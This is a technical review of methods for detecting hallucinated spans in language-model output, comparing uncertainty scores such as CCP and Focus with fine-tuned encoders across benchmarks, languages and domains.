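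*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) describes three reasons why a generator's token distribution can be spread out. The probability may be split between different facts to state next, such as the year someone graduated and the subject they studied. It may also be split between two words for the same thing, such as "art" and "painting", or between competing answers, such as "painting", "acting" and "sculpture". Only competing answers are a sign of a possible factual error.

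### Claim Conditioned Probability

Fadeeva's group designed Claim Conditioned Probability, or CCP, to isolate the competing answers. It estimates how much probability the generator gave to the meaning it chose, compared with all the meanings that would have answered the same question. A program takes the most likely alternatives $x_i^k$ at position *i* and puts each in place of the chosen word. A natural language inference (NLI) model then decides whether the new text entails the original, contradicts it, or does neither. CCP is a ratio of two sums:

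$$\text{CCP}(x_i) = \frac{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails}} P(x_i^k \mid x_{<i})}{\sum_{k:\ \text{entails or contradicts}} P(x_i^k \mid x_{<i})}.$$

Suppose the generator has just written "film", and these were its four candidates.

| Candidate | Probability | Compared with "film" | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.40 | Entails | Both sums |
| movie | 0.35 | Entails | Both sums |
| play | 0.15 | Contradicts | Lower sum only |
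| in | 0.10 | Neither | Neither sum |

The plain uncertainty is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. CCP is 0.75 / 0.90, or about 0.83, so the CCP uncertainty is about 0.17. If the candidates had been "1987", "1978", "1979" and "in" with the same probabilities, no alternative would share the meaning of "1987". CCP would then be 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44, and the CCP uncertainty would be about 0.56. The CCP uncertainty therefore stays close to the plain uncertainty when the year itself is in doubt, but falls well below it when the model is mostly choosing between wordings with the same meaning.

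CCP's accuracy is limited by that of the NLI model, which has to classify unfinished sentences because its input ends at the replaced word. Fadeeva et al. also set CCP to 1 for function words, using a standard list that includes "not". CCP therefore assigns no uncertainty to a false "not", even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The score for a whole claim is 1 minus the product of its words' CCP values. In tests on biographies generated by seven models in four languages, CCP identified false claims better than the simpler scores did. In the paper's example about Madonna, plain probability flags a correct statement, while CCP flags the actual error, an incorrect number of Grammy awards.

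### Focus

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) proposed Focus in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*. It scores only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, write the score of a keyword as

$$u_i = h_i + \gamma p_i, \qquad h_i = -\log \hat{P}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + 2^{\hat{H}_i}, \qquad p_i = \sum_{j<i} \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{k<i} a_{ik}}\, u_j.$$

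All other words score 0. $\hat{P}$ is the generator's probability after weighting each candidate by its rarity in a large collection of documents, and $\hat{H}_i$ is the entropy of this adjusted distribution in bits. The term $2^{\hat{H}_i}$ is the effective number of choices, which is 4 when four tokens are equally likely. The carried-over part $p_i$ is the average of earlier tokens' scores, weighted by the attention $a_{ij}$ from the current token to each of them. Yeh's group sets $\gamma$ to 0.9.

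The carried-over part matters most for names. Suppose an answer wrongly names Steven Spielberg as a film's director, and "Steven" has a score of 5. "Spielberg" is almost certain to follow "Steven", so its own uncertainty $h_i$ is about 1, the lowest possible value. If 60% of its attention goes to "Steven" and the rest to words with a score of 0, then $p_i$ is 3 and the final score is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

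RAUQ, a later method described in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), also passes uncertainty from token to token but uses only selected attention heads.

### Why comparing sampled answers does not label tokens

Two well-known methods, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, have the generator answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers say the museum opened in 1978 and three say 1987, the semantic entropy is about 0.61.

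Semantic entropy is a single score for a whole set of sampled answers, so it doesn't identify which word in any one of them is wrong. If the answer is one word, a program could assign the score to that word. In a biography, one sample may begin with the person's childhood and another with their career, leaving no matching word to compare. Fadeeva et al. make the same point about divergent samples, and Yeh et al. exclude semantic entropy from their comparison because it gives no token scores. A program could split an answer into claims and check each one against the samples, but it would still have to determine which words in a claim were wrong.

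Sampling may also be unnecessary for short answers. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) looked only at the first meaningful token of an answer. They define confidence as $1 - H/\log K$, where $H$ is the entropy of the top $K$ candidates and $\log K$ is its maximum. For the four candidates in the "film" example, this would be about 0.10. On two question-answering datasets, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this score identified wrong answers as well as, or slightly better than, a method that generated ten extra answers and compared them by meaning. Gabriel and Wang caution against using it for long answers, where an error can start in many places.

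### Early evidence from HaDeS

HaDeS reported early on that hallucinated words don't necessarily have low probabilities. Liu and colleagues used BERT-base to calculate the average word probability and entropy of the marked spans.

| Marked span | Mean word probability | Standard deviation | Mean entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 5.85 × 10⁻⁸ | 25.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.58 | 1.49 |
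| Not hallucinated | 1.30 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.67 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.78 | 1.07 |

The entropy difference is in the expected direction, but hallucinated words had a higher average probability. Liu's group suggests that generators reinforce their own earlier choices and become overconfident. The averages are weak evidence for this, since the standard deviations are several times larger than the means and a few spans may account for most of the difference. The probabilities are also strangely small for words that BERT picked from its ten most likely choices.

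BERT-base both made the substitutions and supplied the probabilities, so in one sense these probabilities measure the generator's own uncertainty. But BERT fills a gap using the text on both sides, unlike a model that writes an answer from left to right. Liu's group had also removed the original word from BERT's choices and kept only the most fluent of 20 altered versions of each passage, so many of the least likely words would never have reached the dataset.

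Two simple classifiers for HaDeS used probability, entropy, word frequency, word association and word type as features. Logistic regression reached 62.3% accuracy and a support vector machine 63.7%, compared with about 72% for the encoders. The simple classifiers found only about half of the hallucinations, while BERT found 73%. Some of their success may have come from word type, which is a strong clue in HaDeS, so uncertainty alone may be less useful than these figures suggest.

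### Results on PsiloQA

PsiloQA allows a more direct comparison because its errors come from generators answering questions from memory. Rykov and colleagues fine-tuned mmBERT on the training set and compared it with token probability, CCP and Focus on 2,897 test answers, about 200 per language. The table gives percentages for average precision (AP), which needs no threshold.

| Language | Token probability | CCP | Focus | mmBERT |
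|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 43.4 | 48.9 | 49.9 | 70.7 |
| Basque | 50.8 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 65.3 |
| Catalan | 39.4 | 41.2 | 39.9 | 77.2 |
| Chinese | 49.2 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 73.8 |
| Czech | 40.1 | 41.0 | 43.9 | 67.6 |
| English | 59.4 | 62.5 | 63.6 | 84.9 |
| Farsi | 41.1 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 75.2 |
| Finnish | 66.0 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 75.9 |
| French | 49.8 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 73.5 |
| German | 30.9 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 61.4 |
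| Hindi | 56.8 | 59.6 | 60.1 | 78.3 |
| Italian | 47.7 | 49.8 | 48.1 | 73.8 |
| Spanish | 52.0 | 52.6 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| Swedish | 45.4 | 45.3 | 56.2 | 84.0 |

The fine-tuned mmBERT encoder outperforms the best uncertainty method in every language, by 7 points in Finnish and by 36 in Catalan. Focus is the best uncertainty method in all languages but Catalan and Italian, where CCP is slightly ahead. Averaged over the languages, AP is 48% for token probability, 50% for CCP, 52% for Focus and 75% for mmBERT. ModernBERT, which was pretrained mainly on English, averages 67% after the same fine-tuning, so the result doesn't depend on a multilingual encoder.

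The gap is also large for IoU, the overlap between predicted and true spans. In English, mmBERT scores 70.7% and Focus 45.7%. Across all 14 languages, mmBERT scores between 48.8% and 76.6%, while the best uncertainty method in each language scores between 28.4% and 53.1%.

### The encoder's two advantages

The comparison favours mmBERT in two ways. mmBERT reads the Wikipedia passage that contains the correct answer, while the uncertainty scores come from generation without it. It also trained on tens of thousands of labels from GPT-4o, which labelled the test answers by the same procedure. mmBERT could therefore learn where GPT-4o usually starts and ends a span, which an uncertainty score cannot do.

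Giving Kobus and colleagues' encoder a relevant passage raised its average IoU by 0.10. A similar gain on PsiloQA would explain less than half of the 25-point gap in English. The matching labels may matter more than the passage. LettuceDetect also reads the passage but was trained on RAGTruth, and its AP on the English answers is 54.2%, lower than that of Focus.

Reading the source without training isn't enough either. FActScore splits an answer into short facts, and in Rykov's version GPT-4o checks each one against the passage. It reached an English AP of 62.4%, about the same as Focus, but an IoU of only 25.8%. GPT-4o also made the test labels, so the low IoU probably comes from the crude conversion of facts back into words, and it isn't good evidence that the source is of little use.

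A fairer experiment would train a small classifier on the uncertainty scores with the same labels, and would also test an encoder without the source passage. Until someone runs it, the PsiloQA results are best read as a comparison between two complete approaches. They don't establish how much information about errors the generator's probabilities contain. The encoder is still the better choice for a developer who has the source and suitable labels.

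### Thresholds that may mark everything

The IoU scores have a further problem.

| Language | Token probability | CCP | Focus | mmBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 35.7 | 35.7 | 36.9 | 58.1 |
| Basque | 33.0 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 50.3 |
| Catalan | 28.4 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 67.0 |
| Chinese | 28.4 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Czech | 33.7 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 48.8 |
| English | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 70.7 |
| Farsi | 22.1 | 22.1 | 29.9 | 76.6 |
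| Finnish | 53.1 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 68.2 |
| French | 37.7 | 37.7 | 39.3 | 56.4 |
| German | 30.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 | 55.0 |
| Hindi | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 61.2 |
| Italian | 31.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 66.6 |
| Spanish | 33.7 | 33.7 | 42.2 | 66.2 |
| Swedish | 27.0 | 27.0 | 36.2 | 66.2 |

All three uncertainty methods have the same IoU to two decimal places in English, Finnish, Hindi and Czech, although their AP scores differ. The thresholds were probably so low that each method marked nearly the whole answer, because three different rankings would otherwise be unlikely to produce the same spans. Rykov's group doesn't say this, so it is an inference.

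Marking everything can be the best strategy for a weak detector. If 46% of the characters are hallucinated, marking every character gives an IoU of 0.46. A detector that marks half of the text with 55% precision is better than chance, but its IoU is only 0.40. Rykov's group set a threshold for each language on labelled validation data, and for such a detector, a search for the best IoU would lead to a threshold that marks everything. Detectors that mark nothing could also get identical scores if clean answers count as perfect matches, but only about a fifth of PsiloQA's answers are clean, too few to explain a score of 46% or 53%.

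If the inference is right, 45.7% is the IoU that marking every character would score in English, so the three methods' IoU does not measure their ability to find errors, and AP is the better guide. A random ranking would have an English AP of roughly 46%, so Focus, at 63.6%, is a little less than halfway from chance to mmBERT.

Yeh's group found the same behaviour on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, which they divided into 18,785 units averaging 1.6 words. About 15% of the units were hallucinated. The table gives the results for each score at the threshold that maximises its F1.

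| Score | AUC | AP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

CCP's best threshold flags every unit, which gives an F1 of 0.26. Token probability and entropy do hardly any better. SAR and Focus, which use context, clearly outperform the scores computed one token at a time. SAR weights each token's uncertainty by how much removing the token changes the sentence's meaning.

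The scores in the table came from running Llama 3 8B on ChatGPT's text, so they measure how improbable the text was under another model. Fadeeva's group criticises the use of substitute models for this reason. Yeh's group tried 17 models from several families and found that the choice of model mattered less than the choice of score, but they didn't test ChatGPT's own probabilities.

### Detectors trained on internal signals

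Some detectors combine the two approaches by learning from labels, like a token classifier, but taking their input from a language model's internal signals. Uncertainty heads, for example, are small networks that use signals such as attention without changing what the model writes. *Truth from uncertainty*, an article from MBZUAI, the university where several of the heads' developers work, reports state-of-the-art results for finding false claims, including in languages absent from the training data.

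Ivanov and colleagues trained uncertainty heads and encoders on the same ToolHACE examples, so here both had labels and access to the tool's output.

| Detector | Span-F1 | Response-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 65.5% | 94.6% |
| Uncertainty head | 31.2% | 91.2% |
| Uncertainty head with boundary tags | 33.5% | 90.9% |
| Uncertainty head with tags and hidden states | 35.2% | 89.8% |

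The heads are only a few points behind at recognising faulty answers but about 30 points behind at locating the errors. Some of the gap in locating errors comes from ToolHACE's strict matching rule, which gives no credit to a head that finds only a small part of each error. The gap is largest for contradictions, where the best head scores 17.2% and ModernBERT-base 53.8%.

The heads used signals from Llama-3.2-1B. Ivanov's group does not list this model among those that wrote or edited the answers, so it was most likely a stand-in that read finished text. The original generator's uncertainty could not have revealed most of the contradictions, because Ivanov's group created them later by changing the tool's output. The experiment shows that a small encoder does better than heads on a small stand-in decoder, but it does not show how well heads would do on the generator itself.

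*CORTEX* uses a stand-in deliberately, so that it can check text from closed models. It runs an open model on the answer twice, with and without the source, and subtracts the vectors:

$$\Delta\mathbf{h}_i = \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{source}} - \mathbf{h}_i^{\text{no source}}, \qquad \mathbf{c}_i = \Delta\mathbf{h}_i - \sum_{j<i} \alpha_{ij}\,\Delta\mathbf{h}_j.$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from token *i* to an earlier answer token *j*, so $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the source's effect on token *i* after subtracting the part that came through earlier answer tokens. A small network trained on labelled tokens turns the two vectors into a hallucination score.

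On RAGTruth's question-answering part, *CORTEX* reached a token-level AP of 0.55 to 0.59, depending on the open model. Negative log-probability from the same models scored about 0.05, with an AUC of 0.47, which is no better than chance. Detectors trained on a single set of internal vectors reached 0.39 to 0.46. Part of *CORTEX*'s lead comes from smoothing neighbouring scores, which raised its AP with Qwen3-8B from 0.53 to 0.59.

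The *CORTEX* experiments didn't include a fine-tuned encoder, but they show that training a detector on internal vectors works much better than using raw probabilities, at least when both come from a proxy model.

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) introduces InnerExpert, a detector that uses the generator's internal signals. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. InnerExpert uses measures such as how evenly the router spreads its choice across experts and how much the chosen experts' outputs differ, along with attention and hidden-state scores.

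The classifiers were trained on answers labelled by another language model. Averaged over five test sets, the best classifier for each generator had a token-level AUC of 0.76 for OLMoE-1B-7B and 0.75 for Gemma-4-26B, compared with 0.64 and 0.54 for entropy. None of the individual expert measures was reliable for both generators. Router entropy, for example, had an AUC of 0.57 for OLMoE and 0.45 for Gemma. Unlike a fixed formula, a classifier can learn such differences from labels.

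### The first token of an error

Single-token scores locate errors poorly partly because most of the signal is at the start of a hallucinated span. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, recalculated the generators' probabilities for RAGTruth answers by three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B. Entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated span from correct tokens with an AUC of almost 0.8. For later tokens in the span, the AUC was only slightly above 0.5, the value expected from random guessing.

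The Spielberg example shows why, since several tokens are plausible where the generator writes "Steven", but few are plausible after it. The median hallucinated span in this data is six to eight tokens long. For a seven-token span with an AUC of 0.80 for the first token and 0.52 for each of the others, the average AUC is only 0.56.

A detector that depends on entropy may therefore flag the beginning of an error and miss the rest. This could partly explain why uncertainty heads identify faulty answers well but do badly on spans. It also helps explain why Focus, which carries uncertainty forward, does better than scores for isolated tokens. A fine-tuned encoder is trained on complete spans and can label "Spielberg" as hallucinated even though it was the obvious next word.

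Snel and Oh found that the strength of the first-token signal varied widely from one response to another, and that no score they tested worked well at every position.

### Confident errors

A generator's probability for a word measures how likely the word is to come next according to that model, not how likely the resulting statement is to be true. If the model's training text often repeats a misconception, the wrong answer can have a probability close to 1. Fonseca's group notes that detectors based on sampling or internal signals measure low uncertainty for errors copied from training data or retrieved documents.

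Suppose the generator gives "1987" a probability of 0.98 when the museum opened in 1978. The plain uncertainty is 0.02, and CCP can't raise it much because the alternatives share only 2% of the probability. Nearly every new sample would also contain "1987", so semantic entropy would be close to zero. An encoder given a source that contains "1978" can still detect the mistake because it doesn't use the generator's confidence. Without the source, the encoder might have learned the same wrong date.

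Some of the errors a model makes with high confidence are continuations of an earlier error. Yeh's group found that 9% of the first six words of a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 36% of the last six. Later words are easier to predict because more text precedes them, even when that text is false. Focus partly corrects for this, but it sometimes flags correct words as hallucinated because an earlier word was uncertain.

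Confidence is sometimes higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. In Fonseca's tests, perplexity, which averages token uncertainty over an answer, had an AUC of 0.17 for OLMoE, so wrong answers usually had lower perplexity than correct ones. For Gemma the AUC was 0.61. High perplexity would therefore be a slightly useful warning of errors for Gemma but a badly misleading one for OLMoE.

### What each approach needs

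Since no approach has every advantage, the choice depends largely on what a developer has available.

| Approach | Labelled answers | Source text | Access to the generator | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, entropy | Only to set a threshold | No | Token probabilities | Very little |
| CCP | Only to set a threshold | No | Likely alternatives at each word | NLI comparisons for each content word |
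| Focus | Only to set a threshold | No | Probabilities and attention | Little |
| Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT | Only to set a threshold | No | Repeated answers | Usually five to ten more answers, then comparisons |
| InnerExpert | Yes | Only to make the training labels | Internal signals | About three times the cost of generation |
| *CORTEX* | Yes, for tokens | Yes | None, but needs an open stand-in | Two passes through the stand-in |
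| Fine-tuned encoder | Yes, for tokens | Yes, for grounded detection | None | One pass through a small model |

The choice between an encoder and an uncertainty-based method often depends on access to the generator. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that most methods based on the generator's distribution read its token probabilities, while those for closed models have to use sampled text or a stand-in. Some closed models return probabilities for a few likely tokens, which is enough for token probability and an approximate entropy, but Focus also needs attention weights. An encoder can check an answer from any model, even if the answer was copied from a website.

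Uncertainty scores also suit online detection, because they are available as soon as the generator produces a token. An encoder such as LettuceDetect normally runs only after the answer is finished.

If the generator is already running, simple internal scores also add little time, less than 10% of generation time in Fonseca's measurements. Collecting all the expert signals raised the time to about 2.5 times normal, and the classifier brought it to about three times. The sampling methods, which generated five extra answers, took the longest. For a developer who has the source, a small encoder may therefore take less time to run than the more elaborate uncertainty methods, though someone must first pay for the labels.

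### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Encoder classifiers and uncertainty-based methods can make different mistakes, so combining them might work better than using either alone. Rykov et al. describe an earlier system that took a weighted average of uncertainty scores and the output of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, with weights set separately for each language. Qwen2.5-7B is a decoder, not an encoder, and setting the weights this way requires labelled data in every language.

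HaMI combines uncertainty with a model's internal vectors. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, multiply each token's vector by a factor that depends on an uncertainty measure *P*:

$$\mathbf{h}'_i = (1 + \lambda P)\,\mathbf{h}_i.$$

HaMI is trained on answers labelled only as correct or incorrect. It scores every token, averages roughly the highest-scoring tenth, and learns to make this average high for wrong answers and low for correct ones. This way it can learn which tokens matter without span labels. Agreement among several sampled answers was the most useful uncertainty measure, ahead of token probability and perplexity, but it also took the most computation. The tests measured only whether HaMI recognised wrong answers, so it is unknown how often its highest-scoring tokens are the hallucinated ones.

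*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compared token uncertainty, disagreement between sampled answers, and combinations of the two on seven benchmarks and four models. When all samples had the same meaning, disagreement was no help, but token uncertainty was still typically higher for hallucinated answers on six of the seven datasets. At false-alarm rates of 1% to 3%, token uncertainty alone was best on two datasets and trained combinations were best on three others. The best signal also depended on the generator. Both signals failed when the generator confidently made the same error in every sample.

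Gabriel and Wang found less benefit from combining first-token confidence with agreement between samples. The two measures were moderately to strongly correlated, and using both improved AUC only slightly. An encoder that checks the answer against a source should overlap less with the generator's uncertainty than a second measure of that uncertainty does, so adding one looks more promising. None of these studies tests this directly. A test would need answers with the generator's probabilities, the source and human span labels, and would compare an encoder trained on the text alone with one that also receives the probabilities as input. Snel and Oh's extended version of RAGTruth has all three kinds of data for the answers by Llama 2 and Mistral.

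## Performance on new domains, languages and text generators

Fine-tuned encoders can lose their advantage over uncertainty-based methods when the text they check differs from their training data. On PsiloQA, mmBERT beat every uncertainty method after training on examples from the same dataset. Rykov and colleagues also tested LettuceDetect-base, which was trained only on RAGTruth, on the same answers. It had a lower AP than the uncertainty method Focus in 13 of the 14 languages, although it takes the source as input and Focus doesn't. The table gives AP in percent for five of the languages and the average over all 14.

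| Language | LettuceDetect-base, AP | Focus, AP | LettuceDetect-base, IoU | Focus, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.2 | 63.6 | 43.3 | 45.7 |
| Catalan | 57.7 | 39.9 | 44.4 | 28.4 |
| German | 32.2 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 32.1 |
| Hindi | 33.2 | 60.1 | 17.0 | 43.5 |
| Swedish | 49.0 | 56.2 | 49.1 | 36.2 |
| Average of 14 | 41.5 | 52.3 | 37.2 | 36.8 |

Even plain token probability has a higher AP than LettuceDetect-base in ten languages. LettuceDetect-base and Focus each have the higher IoU in seven languages, but IoU is less reliable than AP here because Focus probably marks nearly the whole answer at some of its thresholds.

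ModernBERT was pretrained mostly on English, which helps explain LettuceDetect-base's low scores in Hindi and Chinese, but not its nine-point deficit in English. The training examples matter more. When Rykov's group trained the same encoder on PsiloQA with the same settings, it reached an AP of 81.6% in English and 71.9% in Hindi.

### Five changes that often come together

Several things differ between RAGTruth and PsiloQA, so this result doesn't reveal which of them did the damage. A detector can meet five kinds of change:

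- a new subject or task, such as programming instead of mathematics
- a new form of source, such as a tool's output instead of a news article
- a new language
- a new generator
- new rules for what counts as a hallucination.

Differences in labeling rules between datasets are easy to overlook. RAGTruth labels information that is missing from the source as hallucinated even when it is true, whereas GPT-4o labeled PsiloQA's answers by comparing them with both a reference answer and the passage. The two datasets probably also contain different kinds of errors, because only RAGTruth's generators were given the source text.

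Rykov's group then trained mmBERT on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, on the English part of PsiloQA, or on both, and tested it on three other English datasets. These include HalluEntity, which consists of the 157 ChatGPT biographies that Yeh's group used to compare uncertainty scores, and FAVA-Bench, which has 902 answers and its own list of error types. Each table cell gives IoU, then AP, in percent.

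| Test data | Trained on RAGTruth | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM, English | 40.3 / 46.5 | 58.5 / 70.2 | 55.9 / 67.3 |
| HalluEntity | 28.1 / 40.9 | 30.8 / 56.3 | 25.5 / 63.4 |
| FAVA-Bench | 14.5 / 18.6 | 14.3 / 23.1 | 14.9 / 17.4 |

PsiloQA is clearly the better training set for Mu-SHROOM. What mmBERT learned from GPT-4o's labels carried over to Mu-SHROOM's human labels. In other respects the transfer is easy, because both datasets contain factual questions based on Wikipedia, and Rykov's group took PsiloQA's answers from the models that Mu-SHROOM's organisers had used. PsiloQA also has over four times as many English training examples (nearly 23,000, compared with 5,034), so its advantage may be partly due to size.

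On FAVA-Bench, all three versions perform badly, and the choice of training data makes little difference. Kovács and colleagues note that FAVA's error types include subjective and unverifiable statements. PsiloQA excludes opinion questions and probably has few examples of either type. A detector trained to find wrong dates and names is unlikely to mark an opinion, which may explain the poor results.

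### New subjects, tasks and generators

A change of subject can be harmless if everything else stays the same. *Multilingual Hallucination Detection for RAG Applications* (Verdha, 2025) lists Luna's AUC on a subject when that subject was included in its training and when it was left out. The results are for RAGBench, a collection of question-answering data from several industries. GPT-4-turbo labelled all of the data in the same way.

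| Subject | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Law | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Finance | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Luna handled unfamiliar legal and support questions about as well as familiar ones, but did much worse on the finance data. Those data involve numerical reasoning, so checking an answer may take a calculation as well as a search for matching text. This difference in the task seems a more likely cause of the drop than unfamiliar vocabulary.

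Min and colleagues separated the effects of task and generator more cleanly, although their detector is a decoder with eight billion parameters. They trained it only on GPT-4o-mini's solutions to mathematics problems, then tested it on solutions by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash to mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems. The table gives token-level F1 (%) on faulty solutions.

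| Solutions written by | Mathematics | Code-Elo | LiveCodeBench-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 49.4 | 41.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.4 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

The detector's score drops by 14 to 23 points on programming tasks and by 14 to 27 points on text generated by Gemini. With both changes, the score is less than half of the original. The detector rarely flags correct solutions in any of the six cases, so most of the drop probably comes from missed errors.

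Performance varies between new generators. The same detector did well on mathematics solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, and on science and finance questions it beat GPT-4.1, one of the models that had labelled its training data. Gemini's mistakes may be harder to find. If so, the drop in performance on Gemini's solutions would reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, and training on them would not help much.

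### Code and tool output

LettuceDetect-large has a span-F1 of 0.59 on RAGTruth but only 0.17 on the programming answers collected by Kovács's group. Its precision on those answers is 0.11, so about nine out of ten characters it marks as hallucinated are actually correct. Its response-level F1 there is 0.68, but flagging every answer would score 0.67 because half of them contain an error.

Part of the problem is that "supported" means something different here, since a correct fix contains new code that isn't in the source. Detectors built for whole answers also flag too much. MiniCheck-7B, for example, has a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50 on this test, the same scores it would get by flagging everything.

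Programming answers are also hard for models not trained on RAGTruth's labels. Kovács's group gave gpt-oss-120b the same general prompt for every kind of source. Its span-F1 was between 0.60 and 0.67 on research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia, but 0.33 on tool output and 0.18 on code. LettuceDetect-large's low score therefore can't be due entirely to its training data.

Ivanov and colleagues compared versions of ModernBERT-large trained on different data, testing them all on ToolHACE. The RAGTruth version is the published LettuceDetect model. HAD is a general collection with many error types. The Glaive data consist of conversations with software tools, into which Ivanov's group inserted errors using the same procedure as for ToolHACE. The last row shows the best language model without any training or examples. All scores are F1, in percent.

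| Training data | Contradictions | Unsupported additions | Offers no tool supports | Span-level average | Response-level average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA, English | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 29.9 |
| HAD | 6.9 | 21.1 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 47.4 |
| Glaive | 30.6 | 24.8 | 32.7 | 29.4 | 56.7 |
| RAGTruth | 10.7 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 44.2 | 60.3 |
| ToolHACE | 59.3 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 64.7 | 93.6 |
| None (Kimi 2.6, prompted) | 56.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 67.8 | 65.9 |

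PsiloQA is the best training set for Mu-SHROOM but the worst for ToolHACE. The detector trained on it has an F1 of only 4.6% for recognising correct answers, so it must flag nearly all of them, perhaps because PsiloQA has so few answers without hallucinations. The encoder also matters, because a two-billion-parameter Qwen decoder trained on PsiloQA reached a span-level average of 44.0%.

When trained on RAGTruth, LettuceDetect detects additions in ToolHACE well but contradictions poorly. It can mark a whole sentence around one wrong number, which ToolHACE's strict matching rule counts as a miss. This can't be the only reason for the poor results on contradictions, since the response-level F1 is also low (42.1%, compared with 90.4% after training on ToolHACE).

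ModernBERT-large does worse on ToolHACE when trained on the Glaive data than when trained on RAGTruth, even though the Glaive data match ToolHACE in source format and in how the errors were made. Training on Glaive helps most with contradictions. About 86% of the Glaive examples contain an error, so the detector trained on them may also flag too much.

Kimi 2.6 locates errors slightly better than the encoder trained on ToolHACE, but is far worse at deciding whether an answer contains any. False alarms on error-free answers don't lower ToolHACE's span score. Adding five worked examples to the prompt changed the span-level averages of Kimi 2.6, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini by at most two points.

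### New languages

Training one encoder on all of PsiloQA's languages, instead of a separate copy for each, helped more on a different dataset, Mu-SHROOM, than on PsiloQA itself. Joint training raised mmBERT's average IoU from 54.8% to 62.3% on PsiloQA and from 46.5% to 57.2% on Mu-SHROOM, where IoU rose in 12 of the 14 languages. German rose from 38.4% to 64.1%, but Finnish fell from 61.7% to 51.7%. Both versions had training examples in every test language, so this experiment doesn't measure performance on unseen languages.

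Herrlein and colleagues tested transfer from English to German using their German translation of HaDeS. XLM-RoBERTa, trained only on the English examples, classified 70.4% of the marked spans correctly in English and 62.8% in German. In German it found 85% of the hallucinations but labeled only 42% of the correct spans as correct.

Developers can also translate the training data. Verdha used Gemma 3, an open language model, to translate RAGTruth into German, with tags around the hallucinated spans to preserve their positions. An encoder with 610 million parameters, trained and tested on the translations, had a response-level F1 of 75.0% and a span-level F1 of 50.0%, compared with 79.2% and 58.9% for LettuceDetect-large in English. Most of the response-level gap was in summaries, where F1 was 42.9% in German and 59.7% in English. For business descriptions, F1 was only one point lower in German.

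Taş, El Huseyni and colleagues (2025) used the same method for Turkish in *Turk-LettuceDetect*. Translating the dataset took about 12 hours on one GPU. Their three encoders scored a token-level F1 of 0.71 to 0.73 overall and about 0.58 to 0.60 on summaries. These figures average the F1 for hallucinated tokens with the F1 for supported tokens, which is usually much higher. If the F1 for supported tokens were 0.97, an average of 0.73 would mean an F1 of about 0.49 for hallucinated tokens. The Turkish detectors are therefore probably no better than the English ones.

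Translated test data can overstate the accuracy of a detector trained on data from the same translation process. Verdha checked 300 German test examples by hand and found that Gemma had left parts of the business records in English. All 100 business examples needed corrections. In this small sample, the corrections lowered the detector's response-level F1 from 92.7% to 80.3% and its span-F1 from 59.0% to 42.7%. Verdha concludes that the detector had adapted to partly translated records during training.

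The translated German and Turkish answers contain mistakes that models made while writing in English, so these scores may not predict how well the detectors would handle answers that a model wrote directly in German or Turkish.

### Whether uncertainty methods hold up better

Token probability, CCP and Focus have no training labels to overfit, which should help them on unfamiliar data. *SeSE* (2025) reports this advantage for its own untrained uncertainty method, which scores whole answers. Two methods that relied on labelled examples, a classifier trained on a model's internal vectors and a prompt with worked examples, lost much of their accuracy when the test data came from another source. SeSE did better than either on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

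*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals. Some had very good published scores on RAGTruth, but none did better than random guessing on other datasets. These detectors aren't encoders reading finished text, so the poor generalization seems to come from learning one dataset's labels rather than from the encoder design.

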